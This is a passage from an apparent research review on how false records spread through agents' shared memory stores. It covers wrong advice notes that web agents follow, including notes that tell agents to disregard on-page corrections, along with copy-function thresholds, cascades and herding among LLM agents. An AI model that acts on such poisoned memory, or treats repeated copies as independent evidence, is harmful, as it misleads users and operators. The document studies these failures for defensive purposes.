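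Unlike an agent that produces a driving plan or a piece of code in one go, an agent working through a longer task gets feedback along the way and might be expected to notice that a record has misled it. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested this with web-browsing agents. They gave each agent a short note of advice, supposedly drawn from past experience, that was correct, plausible but wrong, or about a different task.

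For a task about reviewing a product, the correct note was to find the product's page and click "Write a Review". The wrong note was to use a "My Reviews" section in the account dashboard and avoid the product's page, because the form there "often fails to load". The wrong advice sounds like something an agent might have learned from failed attempts, and an agent that follows it won't try the action that would show it to be wrong.

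The researchers first used 77 tasks from WebArena, an existing set of tasks on simulated websites. Across five models, agents followed the wrong note on their first step in 63% to 72% of cases. Those runs succeeded 17% to 31% of the time, compared with 23% to 49% on the same tasks without a note. These figures may overstate the problem, since the researchers picked tasks whose outcome was sensitive to such notes.

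They therefore built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer tasks, each with a correct route and a tempting wrong one. They chose these tasks without considering how much a note changed the models' results. The table shows the success rate when the note stayed in view throughout the task.

| Model | No note | Correct note | Wrong note | Unrelated note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
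| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 53.2% | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | 62.3% | 6.9% | 31.2% |

Correct notes helped all four models a great deal, so training agents to ignore their memories would be a mistake. Unrelated notes made little difference, so the harm came from the content of the wrong notes rather than the extra text. Whether the note appeared among the agent's standing instructions or below the web page it was viewing also made almost no difference. In some tasks, the note included an instruction to disregard an explicit correction on the page, and success on these tasks fell by 4 to 25 percentage points.

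The researchers emphasise that stronger models lost more percentage points, but a model that succeeds on 11% of tasks cannot lose more than 11 points. Gemini-3-Flash lost the smallest share of its original success rate, 79%, while the other three models lost 88% or more. The results are better evidence that wrong advice badly harms all four models' performance than that it harms more capable models more. All four are small or fast models, so the most capable agents might resist wrong advice better.

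When the agent had no clear plan of its own, a wrong note changed its action 25 to 41 percentage points more often than a correct one. A correct note often recommends what the agent would have done anyway, but a wrong note nearly always recommends something different, so it can change the action more often without being more persuasive.

Recovery varied by model family. When a wrong note diverted a run on the WebArena tasks, the two Qwen models returned to the path they would have taken without a note in only 13% of cases, and the two Gemma models in about 31%. Returning to that path did not guarantee success, because an early mistake could be impossible to undo.

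For Qwen3.5-27B, a warning to verify the note before acting on it cut the damage from wrong notes by 17 percentage points but also reduced the benefit of correct ones by 11. The warning made the agent more sceptical in general without making it better at telling good advice from bad. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how many of a store's records are wrong. The researchers wrote the wrong notes deliberately, so their results provide little evidence of how common such notes are. When they instead supplied memories generated from agents' own experience on 684 WebArena tasks, the effect on success rates ranged from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

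### Errors that leave no trace in the work

An agent that has relied on bad information may show no sign of a problem. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for such signs by running teams of agents twice on the same task, once with clean information and once with errors added. The 32 tasks came from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and each had an attachment such as a spreadsheet, document, image or recording. The errors imitated everyday faults in reading files, such as swapped columns or misread characters.

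The researchers compared the logs of each pair of runs: which agents took part, which tools they used, and in what order. They also checked whether the final result was the same. Across 614 pairs and three models, they found:

- In 39.9% of pairs, the errors changed both the course of the work and the result.
- In 40.3%, the agents took a different route but reached the same result. In one case, stray symbols in a spreadsheet stretched the work from three steps to nine.
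- In 15.3%, the work looked almost the same but the result was different. In one of these, a watermark on an image led the agents to leave several fractions out of a list, although they had followed exactly the same steps as before.
- In the remaining 4.5%, nothing changed.

The 15.3% are the most worrying for a shared store. Many safeguards look for crashes, repeated attempts or unusual costs, but these runs had none, and their typical cost was the same as for clean runs. An agent that finishes a task smoothly has no obvious reason to mark its conclusion as doubtful, so its record would look as sound as any other.

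The percentages do not apply directly to stores, because the errors were in files given to one team rather than in records that other agents had written. They also depend on the model. GPT-5-mini took a detour and recovered in 49% of its runs, compared with 35% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. But a false record is probably harder to spot than many of these errors, since it usually contains clear sentences rather than garbled characters.

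### What steady accuracy can hide

The people who run a knowledge base may judge it by whether agents answer correctly. By that measure, the system that Yu and colleagues built worked well throughout, although by the end more than 80% of the documents it cited were synthetic. This was probably because the synthetic pages were good. In an assessment using GPT-5-mini, 67% of the optimised pages contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the original web pages. Merging several pages into one seems to have brought in correct answers that some of the originals lacked.

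There is nothing wrong with relying on synthetic text of this kind. An agent's short, accurate note can be more useful to the next agent than the long document it is based on. If an agent had written that the billing service was restarting and that the normal limit still applied, the note could have reached every later agent without doing harm.

Accuracy on today's questions does not show what the answers depend on. The synthetic pages contained no new research, only material from the same ten originals. Suppose the true answer to a question changes and the original pages are updated. With the search results as they stood at the end of the experiment, about two of the top ten would give the new answer, and the other eight would still give the old one. Accuracy could then fall sharply, with no earlier sign that the dependence was growing.

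The *Spiral of Silence* simulation shows another way an average can mislead. Answer accuracy stayed roughly level over ten rounds, but the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five search results fell by about a fifth on the two collections with reported figures. In the early rounds, the models often answered a question wrongly even though the top results included a document with the right answer, so a more careful reader could have found it. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models got right, and almost never for questions they got wrong.

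The answers had also stopped changing. Early on, quite a few switched between right and wrong from one round to the next, but later less than 1% did. The overall score was about the same as before, but the wrong answers had become much harder to correct because the documents that contradicted them had dropped out of the top results. To detect this, whoever runs a store would have to track which questions agents get wrong and check whether searches on those questions still return anything that could correct the answers.

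## When errors grow and when they die out

Agents sometimes repeat false records they retrieve. Whether a falsehood takes over the store depends on how often agents repeat it and how quickly true records dilute it. Chen and colleagues measured both rates in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, using a store small enough to follow record by record.

### A store with one question

The store begins with ten records about an invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for the made-up company Baldrix Holdings. Some are false, with one digit of the figure changed. At each step, software picks eight records at random, a model answers a plain question from them, and the answer becomes a new record. The model gets no warning that records may be wrong. No records are removed, so the store holds 160 after 150 steps.

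The researchers ran five fairly small models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 invented facts each. Each of the 220 runs started with ten records, nine of them false. The researchers used the logs to calculate each model's copy function, g(x), the probability that the model asserts a falsehood when a fraction x of the retrieved records assert it.

| Model | 1 of 8 false | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
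|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | too few cases | too few cases | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% |

Suppose the store holds n records and a share f of them are false. Let G(f) be the average of g(x) over all the samples the search might return. The next record is false with probability G(f), so the expected number of false records rises from fn to fn + G(f), and the total rises from n to n + 1. The expected change in the false share is therefore (G(f) − f)/(n + 1). For all but the smallest stores, this is close to (G(f) − f)/n, the form that Chen and colleagues use.

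The false share rises if agents write falsehoods at a higher rate than falsehoods already occur in the store, and falls if they write them at a lower rate. If the two rates are equal, so that g(x) = x, the share stays the same on average. Each new record also changes the share less as the store grows, because its effect is divided by n.

### When a rare falsehood spreads

If false records are rare, a search that returns k records usually finds none of them. The chance of finding exactly one is about k × f, and the chance of finding more is negligible. Suppose also that agents never assert the falsehood unless they have read it, so g(0) = 0. Then G(f) is about k × f × g(1/k), which exceeds f only if k × g(1/k) is greater than 1.

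When an agent retrieves eight records and only one is false, the false share declines if the agent repeats the falsehood 5% of the time, because 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 is below 1. The share grows if the agent repeats it 20% of the time, because 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 is above 1. The threshold is a repetition rate, g(1/8), of 0.125. Chen and colleagues state the same condition for k retrieved records as a threshold of 1/k for g(1/k).

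Retrieving more records (a larger k) makes an agent more likely to see the falsehood, but it also brings in more true records that contradict it. Increasing k helps only if g(1/k) falls faster than 1/k.

The false share grows or shrinks slowly compared with an epidemic. When it is near zero, it is proportional to the size of the store raised to the power k × g(1/k) − 1. Suppose a store has 100 records on a question, one of them false, and grows to 1,000. If k × g(1/k) is 1.6, the false share rises from 1% to about 4%, or 40 records. If it is 0.4, the share falls to about 0.25%, which is still two or three false records, up from one. In an append-only store, the number of false records can therefore increase even while their share falls.

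If agents sometimes make the error without having read it, g(0) is above zero and the false share cannot fall to zero, because new errors keep arriving. As long as falsehoods stay rare, the share settles near g(0) / (1 − k × (g(1/k) − g(0))). If agents make the error unprompted 1% of the time and repeat a lone falsehood 5% of the time, the share settles at about 1.5%, so the loop raises the error rate by about half.

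*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which treats misbehaviour among agents as an epidemic, similarly distinguishes originating a harmful shortcut from picking it up from another agent's plan. Agents might seldom originate such shortcuts but readily adopt them, in which case tests of single agents would miss most of the danger.

### Why runs end near one of two extremes

An append-only store keeps every true record it started with, so the false share can never exceed 1 − t/n, where t is the number of original true records and n is the total number of records. If a store starts with one true record and grows to 160 records, at most 159 of them, or 99.4%, can be false.

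Most of the 220 runs ended either near that ceiling or far below it. The final false share was above 51% in 173 runs, below 31% in 39, and between those values in only eight. The average was 79%, but it is a poor guide to any one store because just 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of it.

Runs can diverge as early as the first write. In two Gemma runs on different invented facts, the first search returned seven false records and the one true record. In one run, the model wrote the false figure, never wrote the true one in any of the 150 steps, and finished with the false share of the store at the ceiling. In the other, it wrote the true figure first, wrote it 148 times in all, and finished with a store that was 7% false.

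The copy function helps explain why one write could matter so much. After the first true answer, the second store had two true records among 11, and a random sample of eight includes both about half the time. Gemma gave the true figure 90% of the time when it saw two true records, but only 7% of the time when it saw one.

Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly adds a ball whose colour depends on the mix already in the urn. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) gives the general result. If the chance of adding a red ball is a smooth function G of the current share of red balls, the share settles at a value p where G(p) = p and the slope of G at p is at most 1. When G is S-shaped, there can be two such values, and *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015) reports that the first ball strongly affects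 which one the urn approaches.

For a store, the lower value is f = 0, where the limit on the slope is the threshold already derived. The upper value is f = 1, because all five models repeated a unanimous falsehood. Near f = 1, the same arithmetic applies to rare truths, whose share of the store grows only if 8 × (1 − g(7/8)) exceeds 1. For Gemma this product is 8 × 0.07 = 0.56, so a rare truth tends to die out, just as a rare falsehood does. For Granite and Ministral it is 1.12, which implies that the truth would eventually recover, but a tenfold increase in the size of the store would raise its share by only about a third.

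A mostly false store still contains the truth, but asking a question once may not produce the correct answer. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and had each model answer each question from eight separate random samples. Depending on the model, a single attempt was correct 13% to 23% of the time, but at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 63% to 75% of the questions. A falling score on such a store can therefore mean that the answers have become erratic, not that the information is gone. Asking the same question several times with different retrieved records would reveal this.

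### Why the average copy function can mislead

The starting share of false entries mattered less than one might expect. Gemma ended with a mostly false store in 10 of 20 runs that began 10% false, 14 of 20 that began at 30%, 15 of 20 that began at 50%, and 30 of 44 that began at 90%. The runs that began 10% false ended 46% false on average, though no run ended near 46%.

Those ten failures from a mostly true start don't fit Gemma's copy function in the table. Its value of 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 is well below 1, so almost every falsehood should have died out. The mismatch probably arises because the table pools different topics. All the runs behind it began 90% false, so the cases with only one or two false records retrieved came mostly from runs in which the true figure had already prevailed. Those cases provide little evidence about topics on which the model favoured the false figure.

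Outcomes differed widely between topics. In one set of runs on nine topics, differences between topics accounted for 69% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between the five models accounted for 14%. All five models ended with stores that were mostly false on four of the topics and mostly true on the other five.

Luck in the first few writes seems to be a smaller part of the explanation. If it were the main cause, a larger starting store should make outcomes more alike, because each write would change the share less. The researchers calculated that starting with 80 records instead of 10 would cut the spread of outcomes by almost two-thirds, but it fell by 6%. They can't fully explain why the outcomes split as they do.

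The threshold therefore applies to a particular model on a particular question. An agent might repeat a lone falsehood 20% of the time on a quarter of all questions and never on the rest. Errors would grow on that quarter, even though the agent's average of 5% looks safe.

### Real facts and stronger models

The researchers repeated the experiment with 36 real countries or regions and their capitals, taken from the public database Wikidata. They ran it ten times on each, starting with a false share of 10%. The false share moved in the direction the threshold predicted in 353 of the 360 runs.

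This is weaker support than it sounds. The prediction for each run used the value of g(1/8) measured in that same run, so it was not a forecast. Only about 19 of the runs ended mostly false, so predicting decline every time would also have been right in most cases. The result mainly confirms that rare falsehoods about real capitals tend to die out.

The models repeated falsehoods less often about facts they already knew well. When all eight retrieved records were false, they repeated the falsehood 41% of the time for the facts they knew best, 71% of the time for those they knew least well, and every time for invented facts. In runs that began 90% false, about 17% of the stores about real capitals ended mostly false, compared with 76% of the stores about invented facts for the same two models. A team's private records, such as the billing service's timeout, are probably closer to the invented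 facts.

Stronger models did no better on the invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o did so in 14 of 20. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half of these runs would end that way. Both models are now well behind the best ones. But these runs also began with nine false records out of ten, and a model with no other source has little reason to believe one record over nine. Greater ability helps only if it gives the agent a reason to doubt the majority or a way to check the facts.

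### Why early checks do more than late ones

A grounded write is a record that someone has checked against something outside the store. In the experiment, each grounded write adds the true figure. The number of false records stays the same while the total rises from n to n + 1, so the false share is multiplied by n/(n + 1). This reduces the false share by 9% when the store holds ten records, but by only 0.6% when it holds 159.

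The effect of several grounded writes is the product of these fractions. Chen and colleagues express it as a dilution L, the sum of the logarithms of (n + 1)/n, so that the grounded writes together multiply the false share by e^−L. Fifteen grounded writes in a 150-step run that starts with ten records can fall at different times:

- If they come first, the store grows from 10 to 25 records while they arrive, and L = ln(25/10), or about 0.92.
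- If they are evenly spaced, they make up a tenth of all the writes while the store grows from 10 to 160 records, and L is about 0.1 × ln(160/10), or 0.28.
- If they come last, the store grows from 145 to 160 records while they arrive, and L = ln(160/145), or about 0.10.

The table compares these values with the results for runs that began 90% false.

| When the 15 grounded writes came | Dilution L | Direct effect on the false share | Runs that ended mostly false |
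|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | × 0.40 | 20% |
| Evenly spaced | 0.28 | × 0.76 | 33% |
| Last | 0.10 | × 0.91 | 40% |
| None | 0 | none | 47% |

The three schedules ranked in the same order for all five models, even though each used the same number of checks. Early checks also have an indirect benefit that the formula leaves out. If nine of a store's ten records are false, adding 15 true records at the start lowers the false share to nine out of 25. The next sample of eight contains about three false records on average, and most of the models usually answered correctly from such a sample. Their correct answers then keep lowering the share of false records after the checks have stopped.

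Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs on three topics. When the researchers accidentally repeated the whole experiment, two of the three rates with grounded writes changed by one run. In a larger test with 44 topics and 45 grounded writes, the order was the same but the relative gap was smaller. The final false share averaged 59% of its highest possible value with early checks, 67% with evenly spaced ones and 77% with late ones. This order is well supported, but the size of the benefit from checking early is less certain.

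In this arithmetic, "early" means that few records exist on a question, however old the store is. A company's memory may already hold 10,000 records when an agent writes the first note about the billing service, and that note is still the best one to check. If it is wrong, adding one correct record cuts the share of false records on the subject from 100% to 50%. Once four of the five records on the subject contain the error, adding a correct one cuts the share only from 80% to 67%.

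Chen and colleagues also tested a gate that admitted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of retrieved entries, which made stores worse when most of their entries were false. They also tested labels showing where each entry came from, which helped only when the labels correlated with whether the entries were true.

### How the search changes the outcome

The experiment's random search treated all records on a question alike, which real searches rarely do. To test how much this mattered, the researchers replaced it with an embedding search. The share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when 10% of the records were false at the start, but rose from 93% to 100% when 90% were.

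In a preliminary check, the embedding search returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, while the random search never returned the same set twice in a row. If new records cannot enter the top results, later agents never read them, and errors in them don't spread. The agent keeps answering from the same eight records, so a store tends to stay mostly true or mostly false, whichever it was at the start.

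The researchers then fixed only some of the eight places and filled the rest at random. Among runs that began 10% false, the share that ended mostly false was 45% with no places fixed, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with all eight. The downward trend is fairly clear, and the rise from 15% to 20% is a difference of one run.

Neither result shows that embedding search protects a store in general. The true and false records differed by one digit, which the question did not mention, so no search could rank them by accuracy. When the researchers checked keyword search on similar stores, it gave every record on the topic the same score and returned the eight oldest. They did not test a store that favours recent records, as GitHub's first version did, and such a store would keep returning new copies. The 1/k threshold is best treated as a guide to random or varied retrieval.

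### Stores that overwrite old records

Many memory systems replace records instead of keeping them all. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a memory with a fixed number of slots whose contents change as an agent gains experience. Suppose that at each update a good slot turns bad with probability a, and a bad slot turns good with probability b. The share of bad slots settles at a/(a + b), where as many slots go bad as recover. If a is 2% and b is 8%, a fifth of the slots will be bad in the long run, and a slot that goes bad will stay bad for 12.5 updates on average.

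A store that replaces records differs from an append-only store in two ways. Its long-run share of false records doesn't depend on how it began, so a bad start does no permanent harm. But that share can reach 100%, because an update can remove the last true record. Replacement can destroy good records as well as bad ones. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, GPT-5.4 did worse when it could overwrite its lessons.

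The formula has not been tested on false records. Yang and colleagues use "bad entry" to mean one that gets credit for successes it did not cause, usually because the agent retrieved it together with something useful. Such an entry may be true. They did not measure a or b, which would require comparing runs of the same task with and without each entry.

They did run a simpler test, blanking out the useful part of 10% of the first round's entries. After ten rounds, blanked entries made up 0.15% of the memory in their system, which keeps at most four entries per task, and 1.02% in an earlier system that keeps adding entries. If each round added the same number of entries, dilution alone would reduce the share from 10% to about 1%, so their system seems to have replaced most of the blanked entries. A blank entry is easy to outperform, though, and a plausible but false one might survive much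 longer.

The analysis also assumes that the two probabilities stay within fixed bounds. If agents write replacements after reading entries that are already wrong, *a* could rise and *b* could fall as errors accumulate. The copying effect would then return, and the starting point might matter again. Chen and colleagues expect most real stores to fall between the two designs, keeping every record but letting agents read only a limited window of them, a case that neither group studied.

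### When many agents share the store

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one model wrote to its own store. The simplest way to extend the analysis to a store shared by several kinds of agent is to average their copy functions, weighting each by how many records that kind of agent writes. If half the records come from agents that repeat a lone falsehood 5% of the time and half from agents that repeat it 20% of the time, the average is 12.5%, which is exactly the threshold when eight records are retrieved. A careless agent that writes a lot can therefore make an error persist in a store that careful agents also use.

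An average may be too simple, because agents run different searches, work on different tasks and sometimes bring in their own evidence. They can also make the same errors on the same topic, as the five models tended to do. The experiment repeated one question, whereas an agent in a company usually writes about a subject only when a task involves it, and may never write a record that repeats what it read.

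*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests this directly with several agents. In its 60 scenarios, agents drew on outside feeds, some of which contained falsehoods, and could also read a shared memory. When the researchers stopped agents from reading the memory, the number of statements that one family of closed models proposed for storage fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per scenario, but the total number of false records written barely changed, from 28 to 27. With Qwen, an open model, the total was 33 false records whether or not agents could read the memory.

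Almost all the falsehoods in that test came from the feeds. Reading the shared memory led the closed models to add statements that agreed with it, but did not spread errors to new scenarios. The loop may need more time, or more writes on the same question, before it adds many false records.

Experiments in which agents talk directly to one another suggest that chance can also decide what a whole group settles on. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which copies of the same model, starting with empty memories, interacted repeatedly until they all used the same label. No label had an advantage, so chance decided which one the group adopted. The paper's own experiments start different models with different labels, for example in a group of 24 agents with eight from each of three models, to find out which model's label wins. The agents in these experiments have no shared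 knowledge base, and a label is only a convention, so neither result shows whether a factual error would grow or die out.

A test of a shared store would also need a stricter measure than counting repetitions. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of errors among collaborating agents, counts an agent as having adopted a false claim only if the agent commits to the claim or uses it as a premise. A group reaches false consensus when the share of such agents stays above a set level for several rounds. By this definition, a record that mentions the 30-second timeout to question it would not count as a copy.

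None of these studies measured copy functions for different agents that read and write the same store over a long period. Without such measurements, an operator can calculate the threshold but cannot tell whether a real team's memory is above or below it.

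## How repetition passes for independent confirmation

An agent that finds the same claim in four records has good reason to believe it if the four writers each checked it independently. If three of them copied the first, the four records provide little more evidence than one, but the agent may not be able to tell the difference. Economists and engineers studied this problem long before agents had shared knowledge bases, and they described two ways it can arise. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop using their own evidence. In double counting, someone treats one observation as several because it arrived by several routes.

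### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them one at a time, and each can see the earlier choices. Everyone starts out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being the better restaurant. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

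That person goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out her own tip for B and leaves only the slight general preference for A, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

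Nobody in the example reasons badly, but when the second person ignores her own tip, everyone behind her is unable to infer it from her choice. The damage comes from this effect, which Banerjee calls the herd externality. If she had followed her tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such a run goes wrong. In its simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p, sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them, and flips a coin if the evidence is balanced.

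Suppose the thing is good and p is 0.7. The first person follows their signal. The second person does the same as the first if their signal agrees with that choice, and flips a coin if it doesn't. After two people there are three possibilities:

- Both have adopted, with probability p(1 + p)/2, or 59.5%.
- One has adopted and the other has rejected, with probability p(1 − p), or 21%.
- Both have rejected, with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5%.

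Two matching decisions outweigh one contrary signal, so after two rejections the third person rejects as well, and everyone after that does the same. If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore 19.5% divided by 79%, or in general

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

If each person's private signal is right with probability p = 0.7, a cascade settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long line of people who watch each other does only slightly better. If 25 people reported their signals and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, with 96% of sequences in one after four people.

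The loss occurs because people can see each other's decisions but not the signals behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when signals are visible, even someone who follows the crowd adds a signal to the common pool, and enough contrary signals will eventually change the crowd's behaviour. Similarly, the note "The billing service needs a 30-second timeout" contains only a conclusion. If the agent had also stored the time of the failed call and the error it received, a later agent could have noticed that the service was restarting at that moment.

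### Why cascades are fragile and copied records may not be

A cascade can involve thousands of people and still rest on very little evidence. In the example with 70% signals, someone who sees the first two people adopt should be about 75% confident that the thing is good. After another 1,000 adoptions, their confidence should still be 75%, because those people would have adopted whatever their signals were. If a single public test, also 70% accurate, then indicates that the thing is bad, confidence should fall to 57%, which is low enough that the next person will act on their own signal.

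Even rare public tests help a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that, with signals that are 75% accurate and no public information, the crowd was in the correct cascade by the 1,000th person 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raised this to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

This seems encouraging for anyone who adds grounded writes to a store, but the people in the model know that most of the crowd is only following, and agents may not. A reader who mistakes ten adoptions for ten independent signals, each 70% accurate, will calculate odds of (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, when the correct odds are about 3 to 1. One contrary test would hardly change the reader's mind. If agents treat each copy as fresh evidence, an error in a store could therefore be harder to overturn than a textbook cascade. The experiment with invented facts is at least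 consistent with this, since Gemma rarely gave the true figure when only one retrieved record contained it.

### One observation by several routes

Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks call double counting "data incest". Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013) apply the idea to online reviews in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*. A customer gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second customer reads it and, influenced by it, also gives a poor rating. The first customer returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one. The site now has three poor ratings, and the first customer has partly been persuaded by their own opinion.

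*Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) attributes double counting to the graph of who has read whom, in which two separate paths can lead from one person's earlier opinion to the same later reader. Double counting causes overconfidence. In the timeout example, suppose a single test call gives the right idea of the service's behaviour 70% of the time. Four independent calls that agreed would justify 97% confidence, but four records that all descend from one call justify only 70%.

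Copied records often contain some new evidence, so discarding all but one would lose that evidence. Suppose two agents read the same note, and each then runs a separate test that supports it. If the note and the tests are each 70% reliable, there are three observations and the right confidence is 93%. Multiplying the two agents' odds together counts the note twice and gives 97%. Dividing out the note's contribution once corrects the error, but this requires knowing that both agents read the note.

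Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's method for removing double counting also requires whoever runs the site to know the graph, and even then exact removal is possible only for graphs that meet certain conditions. The operators of most review sites don't know which reviews a customer read before writing one. The operator of a store for agents could know more, because the store's software can log which records each search returned.

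Some well-documented cases among people come from Wikipedia. An editor adds a claim with no source, a journalist copies it without saying where it came from, and another editor then cites the journalist's article to support the claim. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. In 2008, for example, a student added "Brazilian aardvark" to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as another name for the animal. Several British newspapers repeated the name, and so did books from two university presses.

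Circular sourcing can keep an error in place even after people check the facts. The Casio F-91W watch came out in 1989, but in 2009 someone entered 1991 in its Wikipedia article, and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources confirmed 1989 more than once, but the wrong year was hard to remove because the BBC is normally a reliable source. Editors settled on the correct year only after an American television station reported the mistake in 2019, which gave them an article to cite.

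Dates sometimes reveal circular sourcing. When someone questioned a claim on Wikipedia that the comedian Dave Gorman had taken time off to hitchhike around the Pacific, an editor supported it with a newspaper article. The article had appeared after the claim, so it couldn't have been the claim's origin.

Repetition can also make a claim true. In 2007, an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Books have since used the word, so it is arguably a real one now. In the timeout example, the billing service never needed 30 seconds, but 30 seconds became the team's usual setting once enough agents had followed the note. An agent can verify that setting in the team's code and mistake it for evidence that the service needs 30 seconds.

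These cases are known because someone eventually traced them, so they say little about how common circular citation is.

### The Music Lab experiment with agents

Experiments can test whether agents follow a crowd of other agents. In the original Music Lab study (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs on separate copies of a website, called worlds. In most worlds, people could see how often others had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, so a song's success depended on early choices as well as its appeal.

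*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the study for 168,480 agents from 13 models, using only the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles from the full list, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

Every model had 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others, which measured each song's own appeal to that model. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, the agents chose one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, the agents also saw these counts, but the titles were sorted by them.

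The researchers measured how far the crowd moved from independent judgment by comparing each song's share of recommendations under influence, p(i), with its share in the independent world, q(i). They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all songs of p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)), which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Under weak influence, the agents' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original study, and under strong influence it was about four times. The ratio fell because sorting the list affected people more than it affected agents. People tend to choose from the top of a list, while most of the models chose about equally from all positions when the order was random.

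The next table shows what best predicted a song's popularity. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. "Own appeal" compares a song's popularity with its popularity in the independent world, and "first 30" compares the choices of the first 30 agents or people with those of everyone after them.

| Group | Own appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Own appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
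|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With the small model Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents in a strong-influence world almost completely determined what the other 690 recommended. Among people under weak influence, the songs' appeal predicted later choices much better than the earliest choices did.

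People also corrected themselves over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and checked which half better matched the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. Among agents, which half matched better varied between models and worlds, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Agents might still correct themselves over a longer run, which the experiment did not test.

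More capable models followed the crowd less. Under weak influence, models that don't reason before answering diverged from their independent choices 2.4 times as much as models that do, and under strong influence 3.2 times as much. The correlation between a model's score on a general test of ability and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence, where GPT-5 came close to the human figure. Under weak influence the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. All 13 models are well behind the best ones available now, so current models may be even less susceptible. But even the more capable models in the test did not reliably correct themselves.

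The exact multiples of the human figures deserve less weight than the comparisons between models, because people in the original study listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The agents also diverged less when they could examine 12 songs instead of four, although the main patterns remained.

### What carries over to facts

The experiment shows that a visible count can affect agents twice, when they decide what to read and again when they judge it, and that the earliest entries can then determine the outcome. The agents' divergence is not an error rate, because no song is the correct choice. An agent that recommends a popular song to others may even be doing its job well.

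On a question of fact, what a model already knows can pull agents back to the truth, much as a song's appeal pulled people back. This pull may be weaker for a company's private facts than it was for the songs. Every agent in the experiment could at least read the lyrics it was judging, but an agent that reads a note about the billing service can't observe the service itself unless it runs a test.

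*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives reasons to doubt many experiments of this kind. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for simulations of human society, covering the agents' profiles, interaction and memory, minimal control by the experimenter, the agents' unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and realism. An audit of 576 studies found that 91% broke at least one requirement. Current models identified a study's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases, so they may have been reproducing a result described in their training data.

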